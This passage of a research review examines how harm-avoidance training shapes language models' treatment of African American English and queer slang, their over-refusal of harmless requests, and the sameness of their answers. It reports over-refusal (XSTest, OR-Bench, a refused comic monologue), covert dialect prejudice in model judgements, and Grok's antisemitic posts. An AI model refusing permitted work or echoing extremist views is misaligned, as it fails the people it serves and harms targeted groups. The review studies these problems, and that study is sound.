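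Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same side effect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained their strictest version only on the 22% of documents with a Perspective score of 0.05 or lower. This filtering worsened the model's predictions of AAE tweets more than its predictions of White-aligned tweets. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the filtered model's continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5. Human raters found that most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models were false alarms.

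Welbl and colleagues also had people rate what the models wrote after AAE and White-aligned prompts:

| Measure and model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

(The Perspective rows give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and the human rows give an average rating from 0 to 1, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

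The classifier rated text generated from AAE prompts as more toxic, but the human raters saw no clear difference. A developer who trusted the classifier might suppress AAE further. But the human raters judged only 100 samples for each combination, and with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, a true difference of up to about 0.1 in the original model could have gone undetected.

A model's output can also lose variety with little change in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's samples can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −log(ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts one sample in a hundred and rejects as much text about female actors as it can. The loss on a text of 100 tokens would rise by at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook, even though the topic had nearly vanished from the model's output. A small gap in perplexity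 between dialects is therefore weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

Neither study used RLHF or any other preference training. Annotators in preference training compare whole replies and reward many qualities besides politeness, so a dislike of AAE might affect their choices less. But it might have more effect if they consider standard English part of a good answer.

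### Reward models and AAE

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly with 17 reward models. Some were language models trained with DPO, which can also score replies. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and translated both prompts and replies into African American English (AAE) using fixed rules for grammar and spelling.

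First they checked how often each reward model gave the preferred reply the higher score. Accuracy was lower in AAE than in standard English for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points and at most 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Both replies in a pair were in the same dialect, so this shows that the models judge AAE less reliably, not that they score it lower. Some errors favored harmful replies and others favored needless refusals. When a request for a partner's phone PIN was in AAE, one model scored a reply that gave a PIN above a refusal, though it had ranked the two correctly in standard English. When a question about where to have a sick dog put down was in standard English, another model preferred a helpful reply, but it preferred a refusal when the replies were in AAE.

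All 17 reward models scored the same reply higher in standard English than in African American English (AAE), by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They also scored the standard English version higher when the prompt was in AAE, by between 0.34 and 0.85. A model trained on these rewards would learn to answer AAE speakers in standard English.

The results were different for text that people wrote. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, and human translations of them into standard English. Six reward models scored the standard English significantly higher, nine scored the AAE significantly higher, and two showed no clear preference. This seriously challenges the main result. The rules change spelling as well as grammar, and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text with the rule-based spellings at only about 3 out of 5. Reward models may give a long, formal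 answer with respelled words a lower score because it resembles one full of typing errors. But the tweets aren't replies to anything, so the reward models had to score them without a prompt, which they weren't built to do. Replies that AAE speakers had written to real prompts would be a much better test.

The evidence therefore only partly establishes that biased labels lead to biased rewards. Reward models judge AAE less accurately, at least when it is machine-generated, and Mire and colleagues found very little AAE in the preference data, where more of it might have improved the models' accuracy. Whether reward models penalise natural AAE seems to depend on the model. Mire and colleagues did not train a language model on these rewards, so how much dialect would disappear is unknown. Their effect sizes are in standard deviations, which can't be used directly in the formula for the optimum,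 but even a small penalty could remove much of the dialect if β is low.

### Overt and covert prejudice

A finished model can describe Black people favorably and still associate negative traits with African American English (AAE), the dialect many of them speak. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by adapting the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 language models a tweet in either AAE or standard English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or the same sentence with "I am". The prompt, which never mentioned race, continued with words like "A person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to adjectives such as "lazy"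 and "intelligent". One set of 2,019 tweets came with translations that kept the meaning the same.

When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words like "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in AAE, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in Americans since 1933. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted AAE speakers 68.7% of the time and standard English speakers 62.1% of the time. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

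To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The figures here are from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024):

| Stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
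| Overt (about African Americans) | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Covert (about AAE speakers) | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides language models' racist attitudes without removing them. In their explanation, annotators recognise and reject openly racist replies, but common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and standard English equally.

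The evidence about human feedback is weaker than the evidence that the prejudice exists, because it comes from nine prompts and a single pair of commercial models that differ in more than their feedback training. The results are too spread out to rule out a covert improvement of up to about 0.6 points, which is less than half of the overt one. Hofmann and colleagues also write in their discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison found no significant change in its strength either.

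The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Making models larger probably hasn't solved the problem by itself, because the larger models in the study processed African American English better but showed more covert prejudice.

These associations could reduce the variety of what a model writes even if it never insults anyone. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs the models linked least with AAE. If the same links shape a model's fiction, AAE-speaking professors will be rare in its stories, and no toxicity score would detect this. Hofmann and colleagues did not test fiction, but such a test would be easy to run.

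### Could better labels remove the bias?

If the bias comes from labels, a developer who fixes the labels should be able to suppress abuse and keep the dialects. The most direct fix is to give the judge more context. When Dorn and colleagues told Llama 2 that an author belonged to the group and gave it four worked examples with explanations, the share of its flagged texts that were truly harmful rose from 19% to 40%. Identifying the author's group without the examples did not help. Even with both, more than half of the flagged texts were harmless, and a moderation system usually cannot reliably identify who wrote a text.

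Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it should not use reclaimed slurs even where a member of the group safely could. This is sensible for an assistant speaking in its own voice, but less convincing when the model is writing dialogue for a novel or helping with a user's own post.

Another fix is to collect better data. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, gathered 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 terms. The researchers annotated the examples themselves. Thirty-three volunteers checked about an eighth of them and mostly agreed with the researchers' judgements of harm. One toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of the harmless examples as toxic, and a second flagged 31.16%. The false alarms included reclaimed slurs and also phrases like "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), which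 comes from Black and Latino performers in drag culture.

Veloso and colleagues then further trained a language model of about a billion parameters on these examples. Its score on a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people improved for every group the test covers. It also became better at predicting queer slang, though they measured this on the same collection it had just been trained on. This is encouraging evidence that training on harmless examples can both reduce a model's bias and improve its grasp of a community's language. But the evidence comes from one small model, and they did not test whether the gains would survive preference training with a reward model that had not been trained on the slang.

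They also report that, across 25 models trained on different data, those with less bias against LGBTQ+ people tended to be worse at queer slang. If that pattern holds, a developer could lower a bias score by removing all mention of a community. The correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant, so this risk is possible but not established.

Recruiting raters from the affected groups would probably reduce the crudest errors, such as mistaking ordinary AAE for abuse, since speakers of the dialect are unlikely to make them. But it won't settle the harder cases. In the study by Sap and colleagues, beliefs predicted ratings much better than race did, so a pool balanced by race could still be unbalanced in its raters' beliefs. Chance and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about reclaimed slurs even within their own communities, and argue that developers should treat this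 disagreement as information. That would mean recording who objected to what, so that developers can at least see whose judgement the model is following.

AAE speakers do not necessarily want an assistant to answer in AAE. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 AAE speakers answer difficult questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one writing in AAE and the other in standard English. The participants preferred the standard English assistant, and trusted and relied on it more. The study's 487 speakers of queer slang had no significant preference between standard English and slang, although they felt a greater sense of social presence with the assistant that used slang. Basoah and colleagues point out that people can experience imitation of their dialect as appropriation.

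Reward models that favour standard English replies to AAE prompts may therefore match what many AAE speakers want from an assistant that answers factual questions. The bias can still do harm, because the same speakers may also want a model that understands a question in AAE, judges its author fairly, and can write convincing AAE dialogue for a play. A single reward score that penalises AAE in every context can't distinguish between these uses.

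## Observation of deployed systems: hate speech, refusals and sameness

A chatbot's replies depend on much more than preference training. Developers filter the text a model learns from and train the model to imitate good replies. They add a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see, and may run separate classifiers that block some requests or replies. For example, Google trains Gemini with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then adds safety filters and extra instructions for certain situations, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

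Observing a finished product therefore can't show which of these measures caused its behaviour. Suppose one model answers 10% of provocations with abuse, and a filter stops nine in ten of the abusive replies. Another model answers 1% of provocations with abuse and has no filter. Users of both products see abuse 1% of the time, although the first model produces it ten times as often. Observation also can't show whether training made a product's replies alike, because a system prompt that asks for short, friendly answers has the same effect.

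Some tests remove one of these layers. OpenAI runs its safety tests without the filters it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 both in the Claude app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, and without any system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better in the app. But outsiders can't remove the data filtering or the SFT from a commercial model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training.

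### Hate speech in developers' own tests

Developers publish their safety results in reports called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives separate scores for hate. OpenAI tested two new models, Sol and the smaller Luna, on conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. The score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy. A second test used requests that combined text with images.

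| Model | Hate, text only | Hate, text with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 0.984 |

OpenAI built the test around cases that its earlier models had handled imperfectly, so these failure rates don't estimate how often ChatGPT writes hate speech. Even so, the hate conversations can't have been very hard for three older models, which got a perfect score on text.

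The text test also seems to be small. The smallest number of conversations that fits both scores is 57, with two failures giving 0.965 and one giving 0.982. If the test had 57 conversations, Sol and Luna differed by a single reply. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either model and the June update.

The image scores fall steadily down the table. GPT-5.3 Instant broke the policy in 0.2% of cases and Sol in 1.4%. Violations are still rare, but comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor makes a slow decline easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as Sol or better across the company's safety evaluations. It also reports a further drop on hate in the image test, again not statistically significant.

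Google publishes less, and its cards for the Flash models, the cheaper part of the Gemini range, report only the change from the previous model, as measured by an automatic grader. The table combines figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means an improvement.

| Test | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 |
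|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 |

Google calls the 5.4-point rise a slight regression. It may be, but the change alone doesn't show whether the rate rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 40% to 45.4%, and the first would be much more alarming. Google's staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The tests cover everything Google's safety policies forbid, so there is no separate result for hate. Google has since released newer models in its Gemini 4 series.

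Anthropic's headline results also combine many kinds of harm. The 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply to 98.76% of requests that clearly violated Anthropic's rules. Anthropic again describes the rate of harmless replies as high for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026. A model could do well on such a combined measure while handling hate speech badly, if only a small share of the requests involved hate.

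Harassment is even harder to track. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines hate speech as comments "targeting identity and/or protected attributes" and harassment as abuse of another individual. Businesses that build on Gemini can adjust a filter for each. But Google's published test results don't separate the two, and none of the eight categories in OpenAI's August table is harassment. A model could get better at avoiding racist abuse and worse at avoiding personal insults without its scores changing.

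A reply passes all of these tests if it breaks no rule. If a user asks why a racist joke offends people, a careful explanation, a lecture and a flat refusal would all pass. The scores are therefore of little use without a measure of how often the model refuses when it shouldn't.

### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used test of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Some concern discrimination against invented groups. Another 200 prompts are harmful, so a model can't do well on the whole test by complying with everything.

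The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to the model overreacting to particular words, such as "kill", regardless of what the user wanted to kill. Toxicity classifiers react to reclaimed slurs in a similar way. The model refused less often without Meta's system prompt, so training was not the only cause.

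Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had language models rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious, in ten categories that include hate and harassment. A panel of language models then checked that the results were harmless, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Tested models that rejected more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. Developers at the time could apparently make a model safer only by accepting more needless refusals.

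The trade-off between safety and helpfulness now looks less fixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and gave more help with legitimate ones. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to attach "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and in its 2025 cards it had already reported refusal rates well below 1% on benign test requests. Several training methods now target over-refusal directly. At Google, however, unjustified refusals rose slightly in both Flash releases, and in the first, policy violations in text also rose despite the extra refusals.

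These rates are not comparable across companies or with the older benchmarks, because each developer chooses its own borderline requests. Almost any leading model would now have a very low refusal rate on a test full of questions about killing Python processes, but might not on one full of ethnic jokes.

If the low rates are roughly right, refusals can't explain much of the sameness in ordinary replies. A model that refuses one harmless request in a hundred still answers the other 99, and those are the answers researchers find so similar. Caveats could matter more than refusals, since a developer can remove refusals and still leave the same paragraph of warnings in thousands of replies. A low average can also hide a serious problem for a few users. If 2% of harmless requests are for satire about identity, and a model refuses a quarter of these and no others, its overall refusal rate is only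 0.5%.

Some refusals have causes other than the model's training, such as a separate filter. Techzine reported in 2025 that a developer was using Gemini in a platform that helps victims of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal purposes. After an update, Gemini blocked this material even though the developer had set the filters to allow it. The developer could tell that something had changed, but not whether the cause was the model or a filter that ignored the settings.

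### What comedians wanted to write

Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, studied whether language models are useful to comedians, whose work depends on giving a little offence. Benchmarks of suspicious-looking questions can't measure this. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, they ran workshops in 2023 at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians used AI tools, mostly ChatGPT and Google's Bard, to try to write material they would be willing to perform. They then filled in a questionnaire and discussed the experience in groups.

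Some participants found the chatbots useful for structure or for a rough first draft. Most thought the jokes were poor, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". They also objected to what the chatbots refused to write. When one participant asked for a comic monologue from the point of view of an Asian woman, the chatbot responded with a statement about respect and inclusion, but it wrote the monologue when asked for a white man's point of view.

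Several comedians called this censorship. They argued that safety measures meant to protect minorities were removing minorities' own perspectives from comedy, because a comedian's jokes about her own community use the words and stereotypes that a cautious system avoids. This is the same problem as with reclaimed slurs, but here it takes the form of over-refusal.

The refused monologue and the stale jokes probably have different causes. The refusal is a clear case of harm avoidance blocking harmless text, although the comedians used finished products and couldn't know whether training, a system prompt or a filter was responsible. Harm avoidance probably doesn't explain the stale jokes, because a pun about a cruise buffet is no safer than a good joke about one. Annotators' taste for familiar text would produce stale jokes even in a model with no safety training. Comedy is also difficult, and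 Mirowski and colleagues did not give the comedians a base model, whose jokes might have been worse.

Twenty volunteers who were already interested in AI can't represent comedians in general, and the chatbots they used are now more than three years old. The study is good evidence that these restrictions hindered some writers in 2023, but not of how often today's models would refuse the same monologue. The low over-refusal rates in current system cards don't establish this either, unless the test requests include jokes of this kind.

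### Grok in July 2025

Grok shows what can happen when a company loosens these restraints. It is a chatbot, run by Elon Musk's company xAI, that also replies to posts on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to its published system prompt saying that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies. It suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, named Adolf Hitler as the right person to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

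Four days later, xAI apologised and gave a somewhat different explanation. It said an update to the software around the model had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to echo extremist views from the threads in which users had tagged it. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

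xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, which are easier to replace than a model. But the timing supports it. The behaviour began and ended within days, with no announced retraining in between, so the episode concerns instructions much more than preference training. It also involved no comparison of differently trained models, and it can't show what a model with less harm training would write by default.

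Training is still part of the explanation. Grok was not instructed to praise Hitler, and a model more resistant to hateful content might have followed the same instructions by being merely rude. Grok's praise of Hitler is consistent with evidence from smaller models that they keep much of their capacity for offensive text after training.

Loosening the restraint also did not make Grok's replies noticeably more original. Many of the posts repeated the same antisemitic catchphrase about surnames. A model that is allowed to write offensive text can be as repetitive as one that isn't, particularly if its instructions are to copy the people it is talking to.

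### Different models with similar answers

Training experiments measure how similar one model's outputs are to each other. Comparing deployed models can show whether different models also produce similar outputs, which matters to anyone who asks a second chatbot for a new idea.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied the similarity of models' replies in *Artificial Hivemind*, using about 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots. They found that a model often gives very similar replies when asked the same thing repeatedly, and that the similarity between different companies' models is even more striking. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the replies fell into two groups. The larger group described time as a river, and the other described it as a weaver.

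Reward models may help to explain this. According to *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), Jiang and colleagues' study also shows that reward models and language models acting as judges prefer the typical replies. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human ratings for each reply, instead emphasise that automatic scores matched people's ratings less well where tastes differed or where several replies were about equally good. Training on such scores would push a model towards one reply even when people like several equally.

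The size of the effect is in dispute because the study measured similarity with embeddings. Parikh describes a re-examination by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the study's similarity threshold. Some of the sameness remained under the stricter test.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh avoids embeddings by asking for one-word answers. In the October 2026 version of the study, 105 models from more than 20 developers answered each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times without a system prompt. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring plurals and spelling variants.

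Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools, and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer accounted for 58%. When Parikh asked the models to pick any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

The one-word limit did not cause this pattern. When Parikh removed the limit and took the first answer in each longer reply, oak's share barely changed. Names were an exception. When asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly answered Picasso, but without the limit their first answer was more often Vincent van Gogh.

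To compare models, Parikh calculates how surprising each model's answers are, given everyone else's. The surprisal of an answer a is

s(a) = −log₂ [(count(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where count(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in total, and V is the number of distinct answers. Adding one to the count prevents an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers with 20 distinct trees among them, including 790 oaks and 5 willows. Oak then scores 0.1 bits and willow 7.1. Each additional bit means that an answer is half as likely among the other models.

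The averages ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Mainstream assistants from US laboratories averaged 1.54 bits, compared with 2.50 for models that independent developers had tuned for a persona or a community. Some of these independently tuned models, such as the Hermes models, also refuse less than mainstream assistants, which could suggest that lighter harm training preserves variety.

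The evidence for that conclusion is weak. These models differ from the others in age, size and every part of their training. Much of their variety also comes from sampling less probable words. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer, the community-tuned WizardLM-2 dropped from 3.04 bits to 0.94 and became the most conventional model. Grok 4.5 is another counterexample, because xAI promotes it as less restrained than its competitors, but at 1.17 bits it is among the most conventional models in the study.

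People's answers are much more varied than models'. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first example that each American undergraduate listed in an older study. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of people's answers and 69% of models'. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of them, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

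On 14 of these categories, Parikh also counted each model's most frequent answer as a single vote, so that repetition within a model would not affect the result. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The comparison is not exact, because the students knew they would go on to list more examples. They were also a fairly uniform group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied even more. The models varied more than the students when naming a country. Two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

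Asking for something less obvious increases variety only a little. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Models that avoided the most common answer to an ordinary question also tended to agree on the second choice. When asked for a condiment, for example, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

These results are some of the best evidence that sameness can arise without harm avoidance. Answering "oak" rather than "willow", or "hammer" rather than another tool, avoids no harm. A few categories, such as virtues and philosophers, touch on values, but the convergence is strongest for categories like minerals and kitchen herbs. One-word answers can't be used to assess tone or viewpoint, however, so harm avoidance may still play a larger role in essays on immigration or stories about crime.

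### When the shared answers appear in training

Tests of commercial models can't reveal when in training their answers converged, so Parikh also tested open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. The table shows how often the answers from these versions matched the most common answer among the 105 deployed models.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
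|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT accounts for most of the change in all three, as it did in the reasoning line of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues studied. DPO, the stage that uses preferences, added 4 to 6 points in the Olmo models and subtracted 3 in Tülu. The effect of SFT is probably smaller than the base column suggests, since a base model may not answer the question at all. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise this share.

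SFT therefore seems to concentrate a model's output on an answer that was already likely. This resembles typicality bias, but here most of the effect comes from imitation rather than preferences. Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answer becomes the most common. That answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "potato", for example, is a more frequent word than "carrot".

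The large Olmo model never chose "serendipity" before SFT, chose it 14% of the time afterwards, and then only 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Preference training therefore made this cliché rarer. Something other than preference training must explain why some commercial models choose it nearly half the time, but their training data are secret.

Other comparisons show that developers can change how conventional a model is. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same base model but trained them differently afterwards. They scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits respectively, though the gap narrowed at temperature zero. Successive GPT and Gemini models have generally become more conventional. Claude models did too, until some of the fifth generation became less conventional, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98 bits. There is no clear overall trend when small and large models are compared separately.

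Even settings that users can sometimes change affect sameness. For 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, Parikh found an average of 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. Karouzos and colleagues saw hardly any change in variety when they made Olmo 3 answer directly, but they compared the model's replies with each other rather than with other models' replies. Some of the sameness people notice in deployed assistants may therefore depend on how a company runs a model as well as on how it trained it.

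### People's writing after models edit it

The similarity of models' output has begun to affect what people write. Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. According to Scimex's summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was associated with further declines in the complexity of language.

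In before-and-after comparisons of this kind, other changes can look like an effect of AI. Journals revise their rules, and the people who post on Reddit in 2025 aren't the same people who posted there in 2019. Having models rewrite existing texts gives more direct evidence. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, while the overall meaning stayed much the same. Variance exaggerates the change somewhat because it uses squared distances. The standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, fell by 11% to 29%.

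The researchers also had writing from people who had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits. Those traits were harder to infer from the writing after models edited it. Some people will welcome that, such as a job applicant who would rather not reveal a dialect that employers look down on. But for a novelist or a psychologist, the traces the model removes may be the most valuable part of the text.

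The study does not isolate the effect of training against harm, because the models that rewrote the texts were finished assistants. Most users want an editor to replace a long, rambling sentence with a tidy one, whether or not the original is offensive. Some of the edits may well have removed swearing or dialect, but a measure of complexity can't separate these from ordinary corrections. Complexity falls whether a model deletes an insult or splits a sentence that the writer meant to be long.

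## Trials of methods meant to reduce harm and keep variety

Few trials measure both toxicity and diversity, though both measurements are needed to show that a method reduces hateful text without making harmless text less varied. Researchers who refine safety training usually measure safety and helpfulness, while those who try to restore variety usually measure diversity and quality. The first group could therefore overlook a loss of diversity, and the second could overlook an increase in toxicity.

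### Defining harm more narrowly

Ordinary preference training gives each reply one score, which mixes harm with everything else that annotators like or dislike. Several methods score harm separately.

Safe RLHF, from Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model on human judgements of how helpful replies are and a cost model on separate judgements of how harmful they are. The cost is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. The language model is then trained to maximise r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls while it is below.

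OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) break a safety policy into short statements that a language model can check one at a time, such as that a reply demeans a protected group, lectures the user or refuses. Each statement has a weight, and OpenAI adds the weighted total to the score from an ordinary reward model.

OpenAI introduced safe completions alongside GPT-5 in 2025. This method bases training on whether the model's answer is safe instead of whether the model refused the right requests. The reward multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety, so a reply needs both to score well.

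Suppose a playwright asks for a speech in which a bigoted councillor opposes a new mosque. A model could refuse. It could write a speech that exposes the councillor's prejudice, with a neighbour who answers back. Or it could write a polished anti-Muslim tirade that anyone could post online as it stands. Here is how the three methods might score these replies, with invented numbers:

| Score | Refusal | Safe answer | Hateful answer |
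|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward, r | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost, c | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Safe RLHF with λ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safe RLHF with λ = 3 | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| Rules: r, minus 2 for a needless refusal and 4 for demeaning a group | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Safe completions: helpfulness × safety, each from 0 to 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

All three methods can rank the safe answer first, but in this example Safe RLHF does so only while λ is below 2. This is because the refusal has a lower cost than the safe answer, and Safe RLHF counts that difference even though both are safe. The rules avoid this problem as long as OpenAI's policy is to answer the request. If the policy were to refuse all requests for bigoted speeches, the rules would teach the model to refuse this one. Safe completions don't need that decision in advance, but whoever scores safety still has to recognise that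 a bigot's speech in a play can be acceptable.

None of these methods rewards variety among safe answers. If one safe speech scores 0.80 and another 0.75, training at β = 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.6. The trials of all three focused on safety and helpfulness, so the methods' effect on diversity is unknown.

A separate safety model is also expensive, because it needs many unsafe replies from the model in training, as Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, point out. Their alternative works directly on pairs of replies, as DPO does, and gives each reply a safety label of 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe). The training target for a pair is

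1.5 × (safety of the more helpful reply) − 0.5 × (safety of the less helpful reply).

A positive target favours the more helpful reply. The target is +1 for the safe speech paired with the refusal, so training favours the speech, and −0.5 for the tirade paired with the refusal, so training favours the refusal. Because the safety label is all or nothing, sharp satire is not penalised on safety grounds relative to a blander reply if both count as safe. This is close to what the formula for the optimum requires to preserve harmless variety, although differences in helpfulness can still reduce that variety.

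The method made open models 13% to 15% more harmless, depending on the data, and preserved their helpfulness. The trial's benchmark did not measure diversity.

### Prompts that leave room for a good answer

A model can't easily learn to answer hostile requests well if its training prompts leave little room for good answers. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's replies to prompts that tested only safety. A language model rated the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gave more than 30% of them a 1. Sampling 64 replies per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the ceiling on helpfulness.

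Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts limit how helpful a safe reply can be. This seems right, and it means a low score isn't always a fault. Someone who asks only for an ethnic insult leaves a model little to do except decline. But if most of the safety data consists of such prompts, a model can learn that a stock refusal is the best reply to anything hostile, much as Anthropic's early assistant learned to recommend therapy.

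Their tests on a Llama-3 model show how sharp the trade-off can be. Harmlessness here is the share of safe replies to harmful requests, and helpfulness is the share of comparisons that the model won on ordinary requests:

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety data | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness data | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on a mixture of both | 56.2% | 71.1% |
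| New method (MORA) on a mixture | 96.5% | 79.1% |

(The two mixtures used a different helpfulness dataset from the two single-purpose runs.)

MORA rewrites prompts that test only safety so that they also contain a legitimate request. For instance, it might combine a demand for insults about a Polish neighbour with a request for help with a noise complaint, so that a good reply can be a firm complaint without the insults. The researchers keep the rewritten prompts to which the model gives both safe and unsafe replies. For each training pair, they use the most helpful safe reply as the preferred one and the least helpful unsafe reply as the rejected one.

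Both measures improved substantially, but the harmful requests cover much more than hate speech, and Huang and colleagues did not measure diversity. Their choice of pairs could even reduce diversity. The rejected reply is both unsafe and unhelpful, so the model may learn to avoid anything else such replies share, such as slang.

### Preferring rare replies of high quality

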